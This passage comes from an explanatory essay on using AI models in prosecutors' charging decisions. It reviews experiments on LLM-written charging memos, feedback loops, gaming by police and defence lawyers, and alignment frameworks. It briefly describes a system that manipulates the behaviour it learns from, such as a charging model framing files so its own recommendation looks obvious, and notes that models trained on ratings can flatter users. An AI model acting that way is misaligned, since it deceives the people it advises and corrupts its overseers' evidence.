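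But the program also made the discrimination possible to prove. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was common in British universities and that investigators caught St George's only because its bias was in the code. St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. Twelve percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* later followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. It found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, even after allowing for qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin, which suggests that human selectors were also reacting to names.

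An office with a model of its own charging decisions can look for such criteria by changing only the name or address in a file and running the model again. It can also compare outcomes between groups, but only if it knows who belongs to which group. For this reason, the commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them. Both tests can detect only the criteria that someone thinks to check, and many of the staff at St George's did not know what was in the program.

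### A new district attorney

Even an accurate model of an office's criteria stops being useful when the office rejects them. Suppose prosecutors charged 80 percent of first thefts under the old district attorney, and voters replace her with someone who wants to charge 20 percent. The office has 5,000 old files and adds 100 new ones a month. If the developers retrain the model on all the files after a year, it will learn a rate of 68 percent.

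They could discard the old files, but 1,200 new ones may include very few cases of any unusual kind. By Dawes's rule of thumb, the first month's files would support a model with only five to seven features. The new files may also be a poor guide at first, because line prosecutors who have diverted few people will need time to learn what their new boss wants.

Rawat and Rust recount the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a model that only summarises how people behaved under old policies can't be trusted to predict how they will behave under new ones. Lucas concluded that economists should model people's underlying preferences. Denmark, for example, had always taxed new cars heavily, so economists had no data on what Danes did when the tax was low. They instead inferred car buyers' preferences and simulated a lower tax.

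That remedy works because a change in tax doesn't change people's taste in cars. It would also help the office if the county built more courtrooms, since that would change the prosecutors' circumstances but not their goals. The election changed the goals themselves, so the remedy does not help there. Inferring the old district attorney's values more accurately would only give her successor a better description of values she intends to abandon.

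She can give the system written instructions that override the model, such as a presumption of diversion for first thefts. If the office has split its decisions as Hammond and Adelman did in Denver, she can keep the line prosecutors' ratings of each case and change only the weights. Either method puts her stated priorities into effect the same day, but doesn't cover the many cases her campaign never mentioned, such as a first theft by someone with an old assault conviction. In those cases, the system will keep applying her predecessor's criteria unless somebody notices.

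### A model trained on its own decisions

Once prosecutors start using a model, its recommendations affect the files that developers will use to train the next version. Suppose prosecutors disagree about a certain kind of theft and charge 60 percent of such cases. The model recommends the more common outcome, a charge, in all of them. Busy prosecutors accept the recommendation without much thought in 80 percent of the files and make up their own minds in the rest:

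0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92

The new files show charges in 92 percent of the cases. None of the prosecutors has changed her mind, but they seem to have reached a consensus, and the model seems to have become much more accurate.

A model that recommends charges in proportion to the old files would avoid this jump but would be slow to follow real changes. If the prosecutors' own views moved from charging 60 percent of these cases to 30 percent, yearly retraining would give rates of 54, 49 and 45 percent. After three years, the rate would have fallen by only half the full amount.

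Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more serious version, in which a system changes the behaviour it is supposed to learn from. An advertising system shows people manipulative advertisements and, when they buy the products, infers that they really like them. A charging model could do something similar if it presented the facts of each file in a way that made its own recommendation look obvious. Prosecutors would increasingly agree with it, and the developers would take this as evidence that it had learned the prosecutors' criteria.

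The usual remedy is to have prosecutors decide a random sample of files without seeing any recommendation, and to train and test the system only on those decisions. St George's had comparable data in 1979, when people and the computer graded the same applicants. It presumably stopped getting such data once the computer did all the screening, so it had no later human gradings to show whether the assessors' views had changed.

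An office that handles 5,000 thefts a year and sets aside 5 percent of the files gets 250 independent decisions, enough to estimate an overall charging rate to within about six percentage points. But those files may include only two or three cases of a rare kind. The decisions may also become less independent over time. Prosecutors in Southern County learned their units' norms by arguing about cases at roundtables. A newcomer who instead learns the job by reading a model's recommendations will apply the model's patterns to the files she decides alone.

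### People who learn what the model rewards

Police officers, suspects and defence lawyers will also learn from a model, because they can see which cases it recommends charging. Frederick and Stemen found that prosecutors adapt in this way when they tailor their charges to the judge.

Suppose 100 police reports in the old files recorded an admission, and 90 of those cases ended in a conviction. The model therefore gives admissions a lot of weight. Officers notice that reports with an admission are more likely to be accepted, and start to write "admitted" where they would once have written that the suspect apologised. They need not be lying, since an apology is arguably an admission. The new wording adds 50 reports of admissions, only 20 of which would lead to a conviction. The conviction rate for recorded admissions falls from 90 percent to 73 percent, but the model still gives each one the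 same weight.

The developers can retrain the model on newer files, but the officers can then adapt again. Keeping the weights secret would slow people down but not stop them, because an officer who refers hundreds of cases will learn much from the results. It would also conceal the office's criteria and deny suspects the notice that Debbie Purdy went to court to get.

A better remedy is to rely on facts that are hard to fake. Under the English policy on assisted suicide, for example, prosecutors are expected to look for independent evidence of a suspect's account. An office could require every admission to be recorded and check a sample of the recordings against the reports. Such checks work for admissions and the value of goods, but hardly for remorse. A defence lawyer who learns that the model favours remorseful suspects will have her clients write letters of apology, and a recording can't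 show whether they mean it.

It is sometimes good for suspects to adapt to a criterion. If the model favours suspects who repay the store, and more of them repay as a result, the store benefits, which is what the office wants if it valued repayment for the store's sake. But if it valued repayment as a sign that the suspect would not steal again, the criterion becomes less useful as more people learn about it, because those who would steal again can repay the store too. The office therefore has to know which reason it had, and it can't tell from the old files because they look the same in both cases.

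## What do language models do when the criteria are left out?

An office can also ignore its old files. A line prosecutor can paste a police report into a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT and ask for a memo on whether to charge. The model has no access to the office's norms, and a busy prosecutor may not give it any criteria. If so, the model will still write the memo, but its recommendation will rest on criteria that neither the office nor the prosecutor supplied.

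### What prosecutors' offices use these models for

Companies already sell AI products for prosecutors' work. ProsecutionAI offers to draft possible charges and a memo on whether to prosecute, and promises to turn a day of work into an hour. Callidus advertises help with motions, witness lists and sentencing memoranda. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) describes both and notes that such products rely on large language models like those behind ChatGPT. It also reports that some prosecutors' offices already use AI to draft charging documents and analyse evidence.

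Advertisements are weak evidence of what prosecutors do every day. A 2025 Thomson Reuters survey cited by Pulvino and colleagues covered the whole legal industry, not just prosecutors. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 74 percent named summarising documents as a use and 59 percent named drafting briefs or memos. Automatic case screening seems further off. In a newsletter reposted by the law-blog directory Practice Source, Judge Schlegel writes that some offices have begun to experiment with AI. The newsletter also describes a system that sorts cases overnight and has charging recommendations ready by morning, but only as something an office might do in the near future.

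California law has encouraged a different use by requiring race-blind charging in some circumstances. Researchers have designed programs that remove signs of race from a police report before a prosecutor reads it, but don't recommend anything.

Summaries and first drafts do not decide a case, but whoever writes one has to choose which facts matter. (How far prosecutors defer to such drafts is a question for a later section.)

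### Twenty police reports and 140,000 memos

Pulvino and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT treats black and white suspects differently. They obtained police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City through public records requests and randomly selected 20 that had ended in an arrest. The offences were shoplifting, drug possession and possession with intent to sell.

They made 30 versions of each report, half with a name common among black men and half with one common among white men, and stated the suspect's race. They also wrote a copy of each report with a legal flaw, choosing the most serious flaw that was plausible in that story. Eight copies had a minor flaw, such as a small inconsistency. Four had a moderate flaw, which made some of the evidence less reliable or harder to use in court. The other eight had a severe flaw that undermined the whole case, such as the police having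 arrested the wrong person.

The researchers then wrote four prompts. In the short prosecutor prompt, the user was a prosecutor who needed a memo to a supervisor recommending either charges or dismissal. The long version added diversion as an option and asked the model to consider caseloads, resources and the public interest. It also asked for a score from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 favoured charges. In the other two prompts, one short and one long, the user was a defence lawyer who wanted to know what the prosecutor would probably do. Because the model's output varies, the researchers ran each version of each report 30 times with each prompt, collecting more than 140,000 memos.

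The table gives the average scores for black suspects, calculated from the regression that Pulvino and colleagues report.

| Prompt | Original report | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Defence, short | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Prosecutor, long | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Defence, long | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |

Fourteen of the 16 averages favour charging. The two exceptions both combine a severe flaw with a long prompt, and one of them only narrowly favours not charging. White suspects scored about half a point higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could probably have detected a gap of one to two and a half points, so any effect of race on these scores was small.

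The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had replaced with much stronger models well before the study appeared. The results therefore should not be used to predict what a current product would recommend.

### Errors of law and choices of policy

Some of the memos were plainly wrong. In one altered report, the police stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched him and found a gram or two of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs, since the police had no lawful reason for the stop. The model recommended prosecution anyway, citing the seriousness of the offence. In a memo for a defence lawyer, it predicted charges even after noting that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. Of the memos that mentioned a legal problem, 36 percent still recommended prosecution.

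The scores for the original reports are harder to judge. The model gave an average score of 68.5 to a report about a high school student with a marijuana vape, and 70.9 to one about a person accused of stealing $13 of goods from a large store. Pulvino and colleagues call this a prosecutorial default bias and observe that many district attorneys now divert or decline such cases. But Natapoff found that many other offices file charges in over 95 percent of misdemeanours, and a prosecutor there might consider these scores low. No prosecutors read the same 20 reports, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the model was harsher than prosecutors would have been.

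The defence results also mean less than they seem to, because those prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, and "file charges" is often an accurate forecast. The short prompts never mentioned diversion, which may explain some of the gap of about 11 points between short and long defence prompts on the original reports.

In Dworkin's terms, the flyer case involves weak discretion, because the law on searches provides a standard and the model misapplied it. The $13 theft involves strong discretion, because neither the statute nor the prompt settled what to do. The model made the same choice most of the time, although real offices differ in how they handle such cases.

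### Models of 2026 and Chinese charging decisions

In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on real charging decisions. They collected 4,630 decisions, covering 190 charges, that Chinese prosecutors published between January 2014 and March 2026. In each case, the prosecutor had charged the suspect, found too little evidence, found that the suspect was not criminally liable, or found a provable crime but decided that it did not call for punishment. Only the last outcome, discretionary non-prosecution, depends on the question "Should I prove the case?"

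The models read the facts and the evidence, without the prosecutor's reasoning, and had to choose one of the four. Lu and colleagues scored them with a measure called F1. For discretionary non-prosecution, let *P* be the share of the model's "discretionary" answers that were right, and *R* the share of the truly discretionary cases that it found. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model scores 1 only if it finds every such case and never gives that answer wrongly.

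| Model | Prosecution | Too little evidence | Not liable | Discretionary non-prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average, with two smaller models | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

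The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look because most published decisions are prosecutions, so a program that always recommended charges would also score well there. The last column has the lowest average.

Lu and colleagues also used a balanced sample of 100 cases, 25 for each outcome. The scores on that sample imply that GPT-5.4 recommended charges in about a quarter of the 75 cases prosecutors had dropped, and recommended dropping about a tenth of the 25 they had charged. For Claude Opus 4.6, the implied figures were about a fifth and 7 percent. Both models still leaned towards charging, but far less uniformly than GPT-3.5 Turbo did on its American reports.

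One error involved a driver who caused a fatal accident, turned himself in, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the crime and the surrender to police, but it treated the mitigating facts as reasons for a lighter sentence and recommended prosecution. The prosecutors had considered the same facts and let him go without punishment. The model found the relevant factors but weighed them differently. The English policy on assisted suicide also leaves out how much weight each factor should carry.

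A model can score low here without having judged badly, because the benchmark counts whatever the prosecutor did as correct. Nobody measured how often a second Chinese prosecutor would have agreed, so some of the shortfall may reflect inconsistency among the prosecutors. Chinese offices also publish far fewer non-prosecution decisions than indictments, and the ones they choose to publish may be unusual.

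### Models in the judge's seat

Experiments on judging show more clearly how models respond to sympathetic defendants. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

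*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that sympathy had influenced the judges, at least at the margins. The lecture also covered a later experiment on choice of law, in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner calls the models formalists, meaning they follow the legal rule and disregard everything else. He noted that law students tend to do the same, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

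Formalism suits appeals, because judges must follow precedent. It works badly for charging decisions, where the law usually permits a prosecution without requiring one. A model that recommends charging simply because the elements of theft are present treats that permission as a duty. This would explain the recommendation in the Chinese traffic case and perhaps some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores, though the link is an inference from separate experiments.

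Models also differ in their defaults. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked several models whether a client should break a contract when paying damages would cost less than keeping it. On identical facts, one model recommended a breach 3.9 percent of the time and another 100 percent. Asking the models to act as an attorney made some model families more likely to recommend a breach and others less likely. Rizner and Krzus conclude that choosing a model means choosing a philosophy of contract law. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, and the conclusion suits a business that helps lawyers choose. A prosecutor's office that buys a charging tool may be making a similar choice without knowing it.

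### How much room do written principles leave?

Some developers try to control such defaults by writing principles, such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm". In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much those principles leave undecided. They studied annotators, the people or programs that compare two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train the chatbot, so the annotators decide whatever the principles leave open.

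The method takes one pair of answers at a time and asks which answer each principle favours. The result is 1 for the first answer, −1 for the second, and 0 if the principle favours neither. There are then three possibilities:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** one principle favours the first answer and another favours the second.
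- **Indifference:** every principle gives 0.

Buyl and colleagues illustrate a conflict between two principles with the answers "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". "Be helpful" is scored 1 because it favours the first answer, and "refer to experts" is scored −1 because it favours the second. Since the principles conflict, the annotator's choice of answer shows which one she puts first.

With many such conflicts, the researchers can estimate her priorities. In an invented example, these two principles conflict in 100 pairs, and she sides with "refer to experts" in 70. The method gives each principle a weight *w*, much like a chess rating, chosen so that the difference between two weights predicts how often one beats the other:

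1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁ − *w*₂))) = 0.70, so *w*₁ − *w*₂ = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

If a model sides with "refer to experts" in only 40 of the 100, the difference is −0.41 and the order is reversed. The share of pairs that are reversed measures how differently the annotator and the model rank the principles. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 35 percent means that about 74 are reversed.

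Buyl and colleagues studied two public collections of human choices between pairs of answers, one from the AI company Anthropic and one from Peking University, known as PKU. They used the 21 "seed" principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that asked the public what principles a chatbot should follow. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs, and in the rest they either agreed or gave no guidance.

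The next table shows how often annotators went against a consensus and how far models' rankings of the principles differed from the human ranking. All figures are percentages, with Anthropic's data first and PKU's second.

| Annotator | Went against a consensus | Pairs ranked differently from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.9 / 14.4 | – |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8 / 13.6 | 14.3 / 15.9 |
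| Llama-3 8B chatbot, trained with a reward model | 67.3 / 50.3 | 71.2 / 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 / 0.9 | 35.1 / 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 / 6.9 | 36.6 / 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 / 7.7 | 52.8 / 16.1 |

A reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers use its predictions to train a chatbot. Here the reward models ranked the principles much as the humans did, but the chatbots trained with them did not. The training brought Llama-3 8B no closer to the human ranking. An office that built a good model of its supervisors' preferences might still fail to pass them on to the system that writes its memos. The trained chatbots were small, though, and larger ones may learn better.

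Neither the human annotators nor the three commercial models had a written ranking to follow. On Anthropic's data, the annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, while the models mostly put supporting democracy, human rights and non-Western views first.

Buyl and colleagues call an annotator's choice arbitrary when it goes against a consensus, which may be too harsh. The annotators never received the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let them follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. An annotator who went against the consensus may have made a careless mistake or applied a sensible criterion that wasn't on the list. The figures also depend on GPT-4o's reading of each principle, so GPT-4o's own rate of arbitrary choices, less than 1 percent, mainly shows that it agreed with itself.

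Their comparison with judges is more persuasive. Judges and annotators both have to apply broad principles to unforeseen cases and weigh principles that conflict. But a judge usually gives reasons, other courts can review them, and precedents build up slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. An annotator clicks on an answer without giving a reason, and the trained model can repeat her choice in millions of conversations. Prosecutors fall in between. Their charging decisions affect people as seriously as a judge's, but a recorded reason such as "low priority" explains hardly more than a click.

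### Where the missing criterion comes from

A language model produces text by calculating how likely each possible continuation is, given everything before it. A missing criterion does not stop this process. The model could write that office policy does not settle the case, but only if its training or instructions make that answer likely. Pulvino and colleagues asked for a score every time, and Lu and colleagues required one of four outcomes, so neither experiment allowed for that answer.

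The logistic formula roughly illustrates the result. Suppose a model starts with a *z* of 1.7 in favour of charging, which corresponds to an 85 percent chance. A sympathetic fact that lowers *z* by 1 reduces the chance to 67 percent, so the model is still more likely than not to recommend charging. Proof that the police arrested the wrong man might lower *z* by 3, which would reduce the chance to 21 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores followed this pattern. Small flaws hardly changed them, and only severe ones could outweigh the starting point. No prosecutor chose that starting point, and it doesn't appear in the prompt.

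Pulvino and colleagues suggest that the models' behavior comes from their training text. Charging documents assert guilt, and police reports and press releases describe events from the police's side. Declined cases leave little to publish, so public documents make charging look far more common than it is. Posner points out that models also learn from the "official story" of law in judicial opinions, which leaves out much of what moved the judges. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tested them, because the researchers could not change the training data and compare the results.

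Training on people's ratings can also teach models to tell users what they want to hear, which might explain why a prosecutor's prompt usually produced higher scores than a defence lawyer's. The difference was small, about seven points for long prompts on the original reports.

New prosecutors also fill gaps with their own defaults, like the one in Southern County with the school bus rule. But her default affected only her own cases, and colleagues could argue with her about it. A popular model applies its default to every file in every office that uses it, and that default may change when the company releases a new version. Voters also can't hold the company accountable by removing it.

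### Would a better prompt or a stronger model solve the problem?

Prompts affect the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score for cases with severe flaws fell below 50 only when the prompt was long. In the Chinese test, adding an example of a decided case improved four of the five leading models on discretionary non-prosecution. Adding legal definitions of the four outcomes improved three and made two worse, including GPT-5.4. More reasoning time did not help consistently either. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with a medium amount, while GPT-5.4's score on discretionary cases fell from about 0.45 with no reasoning to 0.24 at the highest setting. Its scores for the other outcomes also dropped sharply at that setting, so the cause may be technical and have little to do with discretion.

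None of these prompts gave the model an office's actual policy. Pulvino's long prompt included instructions to consider the public interest and limited resources, but no information about how much a $13 theft matters to the public or how scarce courtrooms are. If the prompt had included a rule to divert first thefts under $100, a current model would very probably have applied it. Supplying that criterion would be a real improvement, but the model's default would still fill any gaps the rule left.

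Stronger models should make fewer mistakes of law. Whether a search was unlawful is a question with a right answer, and Posner's choice-of-law experiment suggests that models can now be very good at such questions. Greater capability may also help with discretion where the criteria are visible in public records. On the discretionary cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.58, while GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, scored 0.11. But GPT-5.4 scored lower on those cases than another small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scored 0.38, so general ability isn't enough.

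Training a model on recorded decisions may only replace one default with another. Lu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it whenever its answer matched the recorded outcome. When discretionary non-prosecutions made up 55 percent of the training cases, the model identified 95 percent of such cases in the test, up from 16 percent before training. But only 14 percent of its "discretionary" answers were right, down from 37 percent, because it had learned to give that answer more often without learning when it was appropriate. A larger model or a more informative reward might do better, and Lu and colleagues suggest rewarding sound reasoning as well as correct outcomes.

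When the prosecutors in an office disagree, there is no office criterion for even a more capable model to find. If a rule exists but is unrecorded, someone who knows it has to supply it. A more capable model could recognise that its instructions don't cover the case and hand the file to a person. These experiments can't show whether current models would do that, because the researchers asked for an answer every time.

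## How can an AI system be held to a standard that nobody can fully state?

Most employees behave acceptably without a complete list of what to do. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) ask how employers achieve this and whether AI developers could do the same.

### Why instructions are always incomplete

Nobody writes a complete contract, which would state what a worker earns for every action in every possible situation. The parties can't foresee everything, and a clause about an unlikely event may cost more to draft than it is worth. Some facts matter to the parties but no court could verify them. One party may also keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would reveal private information. Prosecutors leave gaps for much the same reasons. A supervisor may forget to mention torn goods, or may leave out a $100 threshold to hide it from thieves.

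Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argue that the goals developers give to AI systems have similar gaps, and that better engineering will not remove them all. Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. After its training, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract paid only for boxes would walk around the vase, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers would say her contract contains an implied term about breakages, which courts and custom supply.

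A rule against breaking vases would not be enough. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the worker should probably ignore the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that developers build systems that can predict whether the surrounding community would condemn an action in a given situation, and count that against the action. Such systems would have to learn a group's norms rather than one person's preferences.

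The proposal is a conjecture with no experimental support. It also predates today's language models, which have absorbed a lot of common sense from text and would probably avoid the vase. Charging decisions are harder because they depend on local norms that offices seldom publish. The proposal also works only where a community has a norm. If two prosecutors in the same office would each condemn the other's decision, a system has no implied term to find.

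### Managing prosecutors instead of regulating them

Bibas (2009), in *Prosecutorial Regulation Versus Prosecutorial Accountability*, reaches the related conclusion that rules imposed from outside do little to control prosecutors. Statutes are too crude, and legislators have little interest in restraining prosecutors because broad, overlapping offences make convictions easier to obtain. Judges and the bodies that discipline lawyers review cases one at a time, after the event, so they rarely see whether an office treats similar defendants alike.

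Bibas compares prosecutors to corporate employees who may serve themselves at the shareholders' expense. Bibas proposes giving voters, victims and defendants more information and influence, to put pressure on the chief prosecutor. The chief prosecutor would then shape the staff through hiring, training, promotion, supervision, and feedback from judges, defence lawyers and victims. Bibas also wants offices to publish more guidelines and data, but the main aim is an office culture that values more than conviction statistics.

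Some of these tools have a counterpart for AI. Choosing a model is a little like hiring, and an office could add each week's roundtable decisions to the system's instructions. But there is no obvious counterpart to pay, promotion, or the disapproval of colleagues, which Southern County relied on heavily. The office has to replace these pressures with tests of the system and limits on what it may do.

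Good management can also spread a bad norm. Harry Connick's office in New Orleans had the orderly internal practices that Miller and Wright admired, and it still won a murder conviction after the state failed to disclose evidence that would have helped the defence. That is a reason to keep some outside rules, even crude ones.

### Fixed outer limits

People can rule out certain facts or outcomes without stating the whole criterion for a decision. The City of San Diego's *Penal Code 741 and Race Blind Charging by Prosecutors* (2025) explains that, since January 2025, California prosecutors have had to remove the race and ethnicity of every suspect, victim and witness from a case before first evaluating it. They also remove words that would imply race. A prosecutor then reads the redacted reports and initially decides whether to charge.

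In *Race-Blind Charging*, a bulletin for Sacramento's police, Lockwood (2024) writes that the ordinary evaluation follows the race-blind one and that some crimes are exempt. If the prosecutor changes her decision after reading the full file, the law requires her to record an explanation. Offices must also collect anonymous data for researchers (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors*, 2024).

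Software can do the redaction. *CA AB2778*, the California bill behind the law, mentions a system that Yolo County's district attorney created with the Stanford Computational Policy Lab in 2021. Alex Chohlas-Wood and colleagues described a program of this kind in *Blind Justice* (2021). It masks race in police reports, along with details that hint at it, such as names and hair colour, and leaves the rest readable. Readers of the masked reports found it hard to guess the suspect's race. The program hardly changed charging rates in the large district attorney's office that adopted it, but the researchers had found little evidence of racial bias in that office's earlier charging decisions.

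*Justice without Sight*, a commentary on the California law, points out redaction's main weakness, which is that it cannot undo what happened before the case reached the prosecutor. Shaffer believes some prosecutors offset earlier disparities, and redaction also prevents them from doing that.

An office can apply this limit more strictly to an AI system than to a person, because the system never has to see the full file. But a model can combine small clues that a human reader would miss. The admissions program at St George's inferred ethnicity from names and birthplaces, and a charging model might do the same from a street, a shop and a bus route. The office should check whether another program can guess race from the redacted files.

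Limits on outcomes are easier to enforce. For example, an office could let the system divert shoplifters or refer them to a prosecutor, but never charge them. The system could still treat a shoplifter too leniently or unfairly refuse her diversion, but it could not start a prosecution by itself. The office could also investigate whenever the diversion rate in one police district differs from the average by more than ten percentage points. Such a gap may have an innocent explanation, so the office should not correct it automatically.

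Outer limits leave everything inside them undecided. A system that may either divert or refer still needs some way to choose between the two.

### Decided cases as precedents

An AI system could be required to follow decided cases, as courts follow precedents. The philosopher John Horty examined a simple version of this approach in *The Result Model of Precedent* (2004). Under it, if a prosecutor's office diverted one case, it must also divert any new case that has at least the same facts favouring diversion and no additional facts favouring a charge. The same rule applies in reverse to cases the office charged.

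Suppose the office diverts a young woman who had no record and admitted stealing a jacket, even though it was worth more than $50. A man with no record who admits stealing a $30 shirt must then get diversion too, because his case for it is at least as strong. If he also cut off a security tag, the precedent doesn't settle his case, and the system should hand it to a person.

This method needs only a list of factors and the side each one favours, without weights. The English policy on assisted suicide provides such a list, with 16 factors for prosecution and six against. In the earlier example of the man who helped his sister, four factors counted against prosecution and one for it. If prosecutors let him go, the precedent covers 2² × 2¹, or 8, of the roughly 4.2 million possible combinations. If they prosecute him despite the four factors against, it covers 2¹⁵ × 2⁴, or 524,288, which is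 an eighth of them. Many of these combinations could never occur, but the contrast shows that an office learns far more from a surprising decision than from an obvious one.

The rule can also reveal noise. If an office charged one shoplifter and diverted another whose case was worse in every respect, no ranking of the factors can justify both decisions. A program could search thousands of old files for such pairs, and a supervisor could then choose which decision to keep as a precedent.

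In Horty's model, each fact always favours the same side, but this is often false for charging decisions. In the train station survey, one prosecutor treated a clean record as a reason for two weeks in jail. Remorse also comes in degrees, so someone must decide when there is enough to count. Language models can compare whole stories instead of lists of factors, and an example of a decided case usually helped in Lu and colleagues' Chinese test. But this leaves the choice of which similarities matter to the language model, and that choice may be the unwritten criterion itself.

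A roundtable could decide the cases that no precedent covers, and each decision would become a new precedent. The number of uncovered cases should then fall over time, unless new cases keep differing from the old ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar practice in contracts, where the parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose because a judge will know more when the question arises than they do when they sign.

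### Written principles that give reasons

A rule that comes with a reason covers more cases than the rule alone. Suppose an office diverts first thefts under $100, and a suspect completed a diversion programme when she was sixteen. If the office diverts these cases because most first offenders never steal again, her earlier diversion weakens her claim to a second. If it diverts them because a conviction ruins job prospects, her claim is as strong as ever, since she has no conviction.

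The two leading examples in AI are documents that developers write to shape their models. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's early method, a model revised and compared answers using a list of short principles. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model used one principle at a time, which leaves open what the model should do when principles conflict. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains its reasons, relies mostly on the model's judgement and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions.

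OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users did not foresee, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. The model should instead point out what the user may have overlooked and let the user decide. If a prosecutor asked for a memo recommending charges against the young woman, a model that followed this advice would write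 it, but might also mention that similar suspects had received diversion.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions rank above developers' instructions, which rank above users'. A district attorney could therefore put the office's norms in the developer's instructions, where a line prosecutor using the system could not simply override them.

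Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Under Horty's model, this seems a serious fault, because an obvious decision settles few other cases. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character. Neither approach specifies how much weight each consideration should get in a charging decision, and Buyl's measurements showed how much discretion such principles leave.

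Writing a principle down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. An office that writes down a false reason will also mislead the system in new cases. If supervisors decline one officer's cases because they distrust him, but the written reason is that drug possession is minor, the system will be lenient to the wrong people.

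### When should the system hand over a file?

Deferral is the remedy for cases that limits, precedents and principles leave open. A system should decide a case *x* itself only if

*L*ₛ(*x*) < *L*ₚ(*x*) + *c*

Here *L*ₛ is the system's expected loss, the chance of each mistake multiplied by how bad it would be. *L*ₚ is the expected loss if a person decides, and *c* is the added loss from asking. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out an early version in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Later methods, such as one by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020), also learn which cases people handle well.

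Suppose a district attorney assigns a loss of 10 to charging a shoplifter who should have been diverted, and a loss of 4 to diverting one who should have been charged. If *q* is the probability that the office's standard calls for diversion, the AI system's expected loss is 4(1 − *q*) if it diverts and 10*q* if it charges. The system can also ask a prosecutor, who departs from the standard in 10 percent of cases. Her decision has an expected loss of 0.1 × (10*q* + 4(1 − *q*)), and asking her adds a loss of 0.5.

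| Chance that diversion is right | System's better option | System's expected loss | Prosecutor's loss plus cost of asking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Divert | 0.20 | 0.97 + 0.50 = 1.47 | System |
| 60% | Divert | 1.60 | 0.76 + 0.50 = 1.26 | Prosecutor |
| 10% | Charge | 1.00 | 0.46 + 0.50 = 0.96 | Prosecutor |

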